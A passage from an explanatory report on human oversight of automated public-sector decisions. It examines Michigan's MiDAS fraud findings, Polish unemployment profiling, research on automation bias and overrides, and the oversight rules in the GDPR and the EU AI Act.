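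The model's flagging of claimants is harder to classify. No person takes part in it, but the safeguards apply only if the flag itself is a significant decision. A court might well find a one-day wait too minor to qualify. It could decide differently if the flag led to a full review of someone's Universal Credit claim, with demands for documents and a risk of repayment.

If the flag does not count and the later review is meaningful, the claimant gets none of the act's safeguards for automated decisions. DWP says in general terms in its privacy policy that it may use AI, but the employee who handles the request does not know whether the model selected it and so cannot tell the claimant. The public register offers limited help because DWP withheld 17 fields of the model's entry, saying they could assist fraudsters. Selman points out that such omissions, unlike refusals under freedom of information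 law, cannot be appealed.

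## Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used software to determine that people had committed unemployment fraud, demand their benefits back and add a penalty of four times the amount. No person was involved in most of these cases, whereas in Britain an official at least makes the formal decision. State law required Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. In its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in a lawsuit over the system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan concluded that software is clearly not a designated representative.

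### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

The software, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), searched claims up to six years old. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains how it worked, mainly in a dissent by Judge Alice Batchelder:

1. An employer disputed a claim, or MiDAS found that someone had received benefits in a quarter for which an employer had reported wages. It averaged those wages over the quarter's 13 weeks, as Robodebt did with yearly income, so pay from a new job in March could count against benefits received in January.
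2. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, by post or through their online account. The agency had to receive the answer within 10 days of the mailing date.
3. If no answer arrived, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Some answers had the same result.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment and the penalty. The person had 30 days to protest.
5. If the person did not protest, the finding became final, and the state could take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

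The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The next question asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. Answering "I needed the money" or that someone else had filed the claim led to a finding of fraud. Four answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic procedure. No answer let people say they had been eligible. The form also did not explain what they had supposedly done wrong or warn them that not replying would count as fraud.

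Most of the automatic fraud findings were made because people did not reply to the agency's letters, according to an investigation by the US Department of Labor. Many of them had stopped claiming years earlier, and the agency made no effort to find their current addresses. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. Auditors later found that the agency had left over 90% of calls to the number on its notices unanswered.

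In Batchelder's example, a person who had received $400 would owe $3,232 after four years, made up of the original $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants, discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The state therefore gained money from false findings that nobody contested.

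### The two error rates

The agency reviewed its own findings in stages. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the first stage, which Michigan Public reported in December 2016. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (11 August 2017) gives lower final figures.

| Review | How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
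| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage, 2016 | By computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Interim results, May 2017 | Computer flag, then some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final results, August 2017 | By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results, August 2017 | Computer flag, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The right comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%, because both figures come from the same completed review. The review covered 49,910 people and excluded cases already resolved through the appeals process.

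In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit attributed the 93% figure to the state's Auditor General. The claimants' lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced a report with that figure and that it came from news articles. The figure did have a real basis in the agency's 2016 review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases, but it did not describe all computer-decided cases.

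The reversal of a fraud finding did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone.

Findings that involved staff held up more often, but this does not show how many errors the staff prevented, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Someone who answered "Other" left the automatic procedure, while someone who never replied usually received a fraud finding. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as including contact with the claimant. The investigators may have done better because they had more information, or because they received stronger cases.

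The review also covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose investigators received 1,440 flags, 880 of them unfounded, and cleared half of the unfounded ones. Of the 1,000 findings left, 440 would be wrong, an error rate of 44%. The rate would be the same if they received 1,000 flags, 440 of them unfounded, and approved every one. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published rate whether staff caught half the errors or none. Researchers can test how well people catch such errors by giving them comparable cases with and without automated advice.

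The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals among staff cases up to May, or nearly 5,000 findings. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, and the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. A reviewer who accepted averaged wages as proof would make the same mistake as MiDAS, even with full power to override it. For these cases, a better rule on evidence would have helped more than a second reviewer.

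### The claims against officials

MiDAS made fraud findings by itself until August 2015. The following month, a US Department of Labor official told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no rule against it. In November the department formally found that the practice violated federal requirements.

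In March 2017, claimants sued 19 agency employees and three contractors in the federal case *Cahoo*. They argued that the defendants had denied them due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property. They sued under a law that makes officials liable for their own acts but does not make supervisors liable just because of their position. Officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from personal damages unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about.

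In 2019 the appeals court refused to grant immunity on the due process claim at that early stage. It observed that "MiDAS did not create itself". The claimants then had to prove what each person had done, and most of their claims failed:

| Who | Control over MiDAS | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clayton Tierney, head of the modernisation project | Led its development | Dismissed, because the complaint alleged nothing specific beyond the job title |
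| Sharon Moffett-Massey, director from April 2014 | Could approve forms, change the system or stop it | Qualified immunity in 2023 |
| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | Could review forms and recommend changes | Qualified immunity in 2023 |
| Debra Singleton, head of overpayment collection | Could pursue debts but not stop collection | Dismissed, for lack of evidence that she took part in the violation |

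The claimants lost Tierney as a defendant because of how they had written their complaint, although the district court thought Tierney had probably had the greatest responsibility for the project. Moffett-Massey had arrived after the launch and later switched off the automatic findings, so the court did not hold her responsible for the automation itself. Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules that treated certain answers, or no answer, as fraud, so the court did not blame him for them. The case clearly illustrates the problem of many hands, including Bovens's point that people inherit practices they did not start.

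The district court still wanted a jury to consider the part Moffett-Massey and Geskey had played in the questionnaires and notices. Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the forms under the words "authorized by". She had the final say over the forms and had apparently made no changes to them.

On 15 June 2023, the appeals court voted two to one to grant both of them immunity. The district court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so only four claimants remained. The state had not cut off benefits that any of them was still receiving. MiDAS had made findings about earlier periods, and the state had acted against the claimants months or years later. The majority thought no earlier case had clearly established that the forms and the right to appeal were inadequate in that situation. It did not decide whether these procedures were unconstitutional.

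Batchelder argued that the harm occurred when MiDAS issued the finding, which made the questionnaire the only opportunity to respond beforehand. This fits the experience of people who first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. It is disputed how many of the four saw the notices in time, since records showed activity on some of their online accounts. The majority replied that, in any case, nobody had linked the two officials to how the agency delivered its letters.

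The majority agreed that it "does not make sense" to let a program make findings about a person's intent, but the majority would have reached the same result if employees had carried out every step. The result seems fair to the two officials, who needed some warning of what the law required. But it does little for future claimants, because the court left the constitutional question open, and an official who approves a similar form can again argue that no earlier case clearly forbids it.

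### The claims against the suppliers

FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software to build MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions advised on the project and helped manage it. Contractors do not have qualified immunity. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but the district court rejected this defence, partly because Michigan law already required representatives to examine claims.

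CSG had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. It had also advised the agency to emphasise that staff could find intentional misrepresentation even if a claimant didn't respond. To its credit, it had proposed a clearer questionnaire that said the inquiry concerned fraud and listed the possible penalties, but the agency ignored that proposal.

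The court allowed the claims against both companies to continue because a jury could find that they had contributed to the harm, even though the agency had the final say. The claims never reached a jury. Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* in January 2024 that the claimants had settled with the contractors and dropped the case. The case therefore established that suppliers may have to defend such a claim, but not that these suppliers were liable.

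### Damages from the state

Claimants obtained compensation through a separate lawsuit against the agency itself in the state courts. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to the lead claimant, Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned his money.

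On 26 July 2022, the court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The agency had argued that the unemployment legislation already gave people other remedies. An appeal could correct a benefit decision, but it did not compensate someone for the state's failure to give them a fair hearing before taking their money.

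The court also held that the state can be liable for what its agents do, even when they are not following official policy. Claimants did not have to prove that Tierney, Geskey or Moffett-Massey had caused a particular fault, a requirement that had defeated much of the federal case. Two of the three dissenting judges objected that only the legislature should create such a right to damages. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but thought it ruled them out in this case. The objection about judicial power is reasonable, but it would have left these claimants waiting for help from a legislature that had drawn on the penalty fund.

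In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people would share the money, which is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said everyone would receive more than they had lost. The agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds after its review. MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reported that this money would come partly from the fund that held the penalties.

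None of the court cases ended with an order for an official to pay damages. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's parent body had moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects" in January 2017. She faced some scrutiny in *Cahoo*, where she had to answer questions under oath. But Michelle Beebe, who took over the unemployment programme, said her approach was to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

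### The replacement system

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, uses MiDAS to argue that harmful welfare systems are easy to start and hard to reverse. In his account, one administrative decision activated MiDAS, whereas reversing it took nine years and $20 million. His nine-year figure combines stopping the system with compensating people. The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings after 22 months, and compensation took most of the nine years. Stopping the system was much faster than going through the courts, but still too slow for the people it had accused.

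The agency kept using MiDAS for other work, but trained staff decided all fraud cases. In 2022 it announced a $78 million replacement, which it later expected to be fully working in 2025. The new system, MiUI, launched on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want it to automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims.

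## Tests of whether officials correct automated advice

Researchers have used agencies' records and experiments, some of them with officials, to look for three kinds of error in how people respond to automated advice. Automation bias includes following a wrong recommendation and overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype.

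### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to divide unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe the procedure:

1. The software took the answers to eight questions, such as age, sex and education, from existing records.
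2. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose from standard answers to another 16 questions. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the options.
3. The software scored the answers and assigned a profile.
4. The counsellor accepted the profile or changed it. Anyone who changed it was supposed to type a justification.

People in the second profile could apply for the most help. The third profile covered about a third of the unemployed and gave them no access to the regular programmes. Local offices seldom ran the special programmes meant for this group, so most people in it got nothing. People in this group also had no procedure for appealing against their profile.

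According to a ministry letter from 2015, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014, so this rate means one or two changes per caseload. Later figures for the share of profiles changed were higher but still below 4%.

Counsellors' interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer, and most took four minutes or less in 2015. Overriding the result added work, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

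The ministry had promoted the tool as objective, but many users apparently did not believe this. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. Automation bias, in the usual sense of trusting the computer too much, therefore explains only part of this reluctance.

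Counsellors also influenced results without overriding them. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so a counsellor might record a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. The official override rate does not count adjustments that counsellors made through the answers they recorded, including those that harmed the unemployed person.

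Counsellors rarely overrode the software despite its flaws. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the developers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70% for the second profile and 15% for each of the others, and expected this to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. One adjustment to the formula could therefore reclassify a far larger share of people than all the counsellors' overrides.

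Outsiders brought the scheme to an end. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court for the questions and scoring rules, which the ministry had kept secret. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the system, found it ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government had abolished profiling by December 2019. The ruling concerned who had authorised the use of the data, so it did not settle whether a counsellor's approval was a real safeguard.

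### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate of 0.6% could come from an excellent system or a useless reviewer. Suppose two agencies each make 1,000 recommendations:

| | Good software, careful reviewer | Bad software, idle reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 6 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations changed | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
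| Wrong results that remain | 0 | 194 |

To tell these agencies apart, someone has to examine the recommendations that officials accepted. Another official could decide a random sample again without seeing the software's answer. A sample of 300 accepted cases would contain about 59 wrong results at the second agency and none at the first. The agency could also mix in test cases with known errors and count how many its reviewers caught. It would need to check the overrides as well, because an official who changes correct recommendations makes the results worse. (Michigan's published error rates left out everyone whom investigators had cleared, so they could not settle this question either.)

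These checks require a standard for the right answer. One is easy enough to set for a missing payslip, but Polish legislation said only that help should be "appropriate" to a person's needs, so two careful counsellors might reasonably have chosen different profiles for the same person. The agency would then have to measure how often counsellors disagreed with each other before treating disagreement with the software as an error.

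Officials may also leave an error alone to save their overrides for more serious cases. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override only a limited number of recommendations, perhaps because managers become suspicious or places in a programme run out. In the model, the caseworker should use an override only if the benefit is at least as great as the expected value of keeping it for later.

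In the simplest version, the caseworker has two decisions left and one override. Suppose a recommendation has a 50% chance of already being best, and overriding it when it is not brings an average benefit of 10 units. Saving the override for the last decision then has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. A rational caseworker would therefore knowingly leave an error in the first decision if correcting it would benefit the client by only 4 units.

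Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the override rate does not depend on the size of the benefits. If every benefit is ten times as large, the value of saving an override also rises tenfold, so the caseworker overrides equally often. A low rate therefore does not mean that little is at stake in the cases the caseworker leaves alone. Polish counsellors had no fixed quota, but the paperwork and monitoring may have made them ration their overrides in a similar way.

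The same researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignments more often when scarce housing had just become available. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past assignments, so the caseworkers were not necessarily responding to software. Still, the figures suggest that an override rate can rise or fall without any change in the quality of the recommendations.

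### Whether people trust algorithms too much

Agency records rarely show what the official would have decided without the software. An experimenter can find out by giving comparable people different advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

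The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, produced the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

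The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody had tested these civil servants before the scandal, and they might have behaved the same way then. Some may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

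These results are only partly reassuring, because the experiments measured whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser. Someone who accepts bad advice from both would show no automation bias on this measure but would still approve the software's mistakes. The experiments did not measure how many errors a reviewer catches, which is what an agency wants to know.

Police officers also seem to judge advice by whether they already agree with it. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition, and some came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that confirmed their own judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

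An experienced officer who behaves this way may reject a bad recommendation, as a reviewer should. But the officer will also reject a good recommendation that contradicts a prejudice, so a fairer algorithm may not produce fairer policing. The result for explanations is weaker evidence because the sample was small. If each officer saw only one version, about 62 received an explanation and 62 did not, and a test of that size could easily miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. An explanation might also help more if it identified a fact the official could check, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare.

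Researchers led by Gaudeul at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected those choices. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

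A reviewer who sees one application at a time can hardly notice that a system favours men, because the pattern appears only across many cases. This limits what the experiment can show about a reviewer's diligence. For the same reason, an official asked to "watch for discrimination" in individual files cannot do it well. Someone else has to compare the results for different groups, as DWP did for its fraud model, and that person needs the power to change the rule.

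### Whether overrides make decisions better

Rejecting advice is useful only if the official's own decision is better. In the 2025 paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it.

The judges' performance is hard to measure because a court learns how released defendants behave, but never how detained defendants would have behaved. The economists used the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

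The successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm did not have. They were also less likely to overreact to striking events. A court that banned overrides would probably improve its average accuracy but lose what those judges add. To keep only the useful overrides, a court would have to track each judge's results over many cases.

The bail algorithm predicts future behaviour, and people are often bad at improving on such predictions. Many of the wrong benefit decisions in Australia and Britain came instead from an incorrect assumption about an existing fact, such as when someone had earned their wages or where they lived. An official can correct such an error with a payslip or payroll record, without being a good forecaster. The 90% figure should therefore not discourage agencies from employing people to check facts.

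Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence that reviewers can improve decisions. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, which let researchers see how the workers responded.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Though they knew little about the algorithm, they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. This independent information probably mattered more than understanding the algorithm.

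*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a later study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues of four years of decisions at the same hotline. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to nine points. A smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right, and the effect on accuracy was less clear. Even so, the workers partly corrected a pattern that the overseers in the European experiment did not correct.

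Advice from language models may be harder to resist because it comes with fluent reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received ordinary advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the second group's scores on the cases with errors were about 23 percentage points lower. The participants were doctors, not benefit officials, but they had more professional training than most people who review automated decisions, and they knew that AI can be wrong.

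### Green's case against oversight requirements

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. According to Green, people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, but the promise of oversight makes the algorithm seem safe enough to use. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

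Green proposes that, rather than simply removing the reviewer, governments should make an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. The agency should also produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public should be able to examine both the justification and the evidence before the system goes into use. The agency would then have to answer for the whole arrangement before any reviewer could be blamed for one case.

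The Polish case supports much of this argument. The ministry could say that counsellors had the final word, although it gave them a few minutes per interview and monitored those who disagreed with the formula. Counsellors had reason to fear blame for changing a profile, while the officials who had set the formula's quotas were not visible. The Allegheny evidence is harder to reconcile with Green's claim that people cannot perform oversight, because workers there caught wrong scores on difficult cases in a real agency.

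Defenders of oversight can therefore reply that poor results often reflect poor working conditions, which agencies can improve by giving reviewers fewer cases, better information and less reason to fear disagreeing with the computer. Also, without reviewers, a claimant with an unusual problem would depend entirely on appeals. This is a good reason to keep reviewers, but it does not justify an agency in assuming that its own reviewers are effective.

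Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency whose reviewers work in good conditions should be able to show that they catch errors. The remaining disagreement is over what to do before there is evidence. An agency could start with human oversight and improve it as problems appear, or keep the algorithm out of use until a trial succeeds. Waiting is easier to justify for a system that stops someone's income than for one that shifts their place in a queue by a day. If a harmful system is already in use, adding weak human review may delay the decision to switch it off.

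### Conditions that improve review

Telling reviewers how the software fails seems to help. In an experiment with an AI-supported dashboard, participants who received information about possible system errors checked the data more thoroughly and rated their own decisions more highly. Participants reminded of their responsibility did not. More checking does not always produce better decisions. The researchers also recommended showing people less aggregated data, so that they can see what is behind a summary score.

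The result on responsibility is awkward for laws that work mainly by naming an official, but accountability can still help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable to other people for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer who expects questions about accuracy has a reason to check, whereas a general reminder of responsibility may only make the reviewer anxious.

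The rules on which decisions reviewers have to explain also matter. Polish counsellors had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the software, so accepting a bad profile was the safer choice. An agency could remove this imbalance by asking officials to justify a random sample of acceptances too. Nobody tested this in Poland, but the idea follows from what counsellors told researchers. The sample would also provide the data needed to interpret the override rate.

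Reviewers need enough time to use the information they have. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that studies have linked time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. A counsellor with 20 seconds per question could not have followed up a surprising answer, even with perfect information about the algorithm. Extra time would help less if officials had no other source of facts, as with the HMRC staff who had only the travel match.

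Officials also need skill to correct automated advice, and automation can weaken it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Public Services* (2026) describes two cases in which automated systems eroded workers' competence and gave many citizens a worse service. After a few years of automating all the easy cases, an agency may have new staff who have never learned to decide one themselves. They would have trouble recognising a wrong result, even with plenty of time and permission to override it.

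Changing one condition may achieve little if the others stay the same. *How Context Matters*, based on the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all affect how staff oversee an algorithm. Saxena and Guha saw more success during two years of observation at an American child welfare agency. A simple tool helped caseworkers consider a child's trauma and led to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the support needed to use it properly.

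## European and Canadian rules on human oversight

The European Union and Canada both have rules that require a person to take part in some automated decisions or to supervise the software behind them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software of any kind makes alone. The EU's AI Act sets out what a human overseer must be able to do, but only for certain AI systems. Canada's federal government scores each system's likely impact and sets the amount of human involvement accordingly.

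### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need such a law, and Finland's 2023 act, which provides for free human review, is one example.

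The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having someone approve each result and then saying that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

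The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling closed an accountability gap. On SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

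The ruling concerned a private company that sends scores to other businesses, but its reasoning probably applies to public agencies too. Polish job counsellors, for example, changed fewer than 4% of the software's profiles, so they evidently drew strongly on them. A fraud score that only selects a claim for checking is a harder case, as it is under Britain's new rules, because a court would have to decide whether the check itself significantly affects the claimant.

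National law can authorise a score that counts as a decision, but people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result. A reviewer can therefore override one output, usually after the person has complained. Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must know or give the reviewer power to change the rule or stop the system.

That is a serious limit when the rule itself is wrong, as with Robodebt's income averaging. However, the court also held that national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, one of which is that personal data must be accurate. A claimant could use that principle to challenge the averaged earnings themselves.

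### The overseer's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system, and the "deployer", which uses it. A benefits agency that buys a fraud model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must make effective human oversight possible under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that provision. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The two articles cover the four powers of control unevenly:

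| Power | What the Act requires | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the reasons | The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly | An express right to see the facts and rules behind each result |
| Override one result | The overseer can disregard or reverse the output and has the authority to do so | A minimum amount of time for each case |
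| Change the rule | The overseer can detect faults, and the agency must report certain risks to the provider | Any power for the overseer to change the model |
| Stop the system | The overseer can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and the agency must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | A named official who can order the suspension |

The overseer's abilities only have to be "appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some discretion. An overseer can also interpret an output correctly without knowing the reason for it. Reviewers in the Dutch benefits office never learned the reasons for the outputs they saw.

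Article 14 is clearer in expecting an overseer to have the power to override. Australia's aged-care delegates lack that power, because they must approve the level the formula produces. An EU government would find it difficult to remove the power through its own rules, because an EU regulation takes precedence over national law.

All of these duties fall on organisations. Neither article makes the overseer personally answerable for a mistake, so that still depends on national law, such as section 118 of Finland's constitution. The Act could help an official answer blame if the agency had not provided the required training. But an agency with a signed training certificate for every reviewer would find it easier to blame the reviewer.

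The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other legislation sets a different period. That minimum is very short for correcting benefit and tax errors. The Finnish student whose study time Kela miscalculated in 2015 did not get a correction until 2019.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for the police and border authorities. If each person independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch three-quarters. The Act has no such rule for benefits, where a false result can leave a family without its income.

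### Benefits, taxes and hand-written rules

The Act classes AI as high-risk if a public authority intends to use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Adding a human reviewer has "no effect" on this classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, for example, a system that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit applications and passes them to a case handler is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The British government's assurance that a person always decides would therefore not exempt its fraud model from such a law.

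Some supporting tools are exempt from high-risk classification if they do narrow or preparatory work and do not profile people. According to examples on the European Commission's AI Act website, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about an applicant's eligibility, but exempt if it only looks up facts such as the applicant's age. Software that summarises medical reports is also exempt, as long as the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

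This exemption depends on human review. A busy case handler may read only the summary, and if it omits a diagnosis, the applicant may lose a benefit because of a tool that is exempt from all the high-risk duties.

Taxation gets much less protection. Under the European Commission's draft, tax remission is not a benefit, even if it supports people financially. Administrative tax work, including compliance checks that are not punitive, does not count as law enforcement, which is another high-risk category. A tax office could therefore use a learning model to choose returns for ordinary checks without giving anyone the powers in Article 14. (Software for investigating tax crimes can still be high-risk.)

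Whether software is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends more on its purpose than on which agency uses it. The Dutch tax authority's risk model would have been high-risk because it dealt with childcare benefit. If the Netherlands had helped the same parents through a tax deduction, the model probably would not have been. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply in either case, although the GDPR's preamble expressly lists monitoring tax evasion among the purposes for which legislation may authorise automated decisions.

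The Act also applies only to software that meets its definition of AI, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. The central part of the definition, quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, is that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, this excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. National Law Review adds that simple predictions based on averages do not qualify either.

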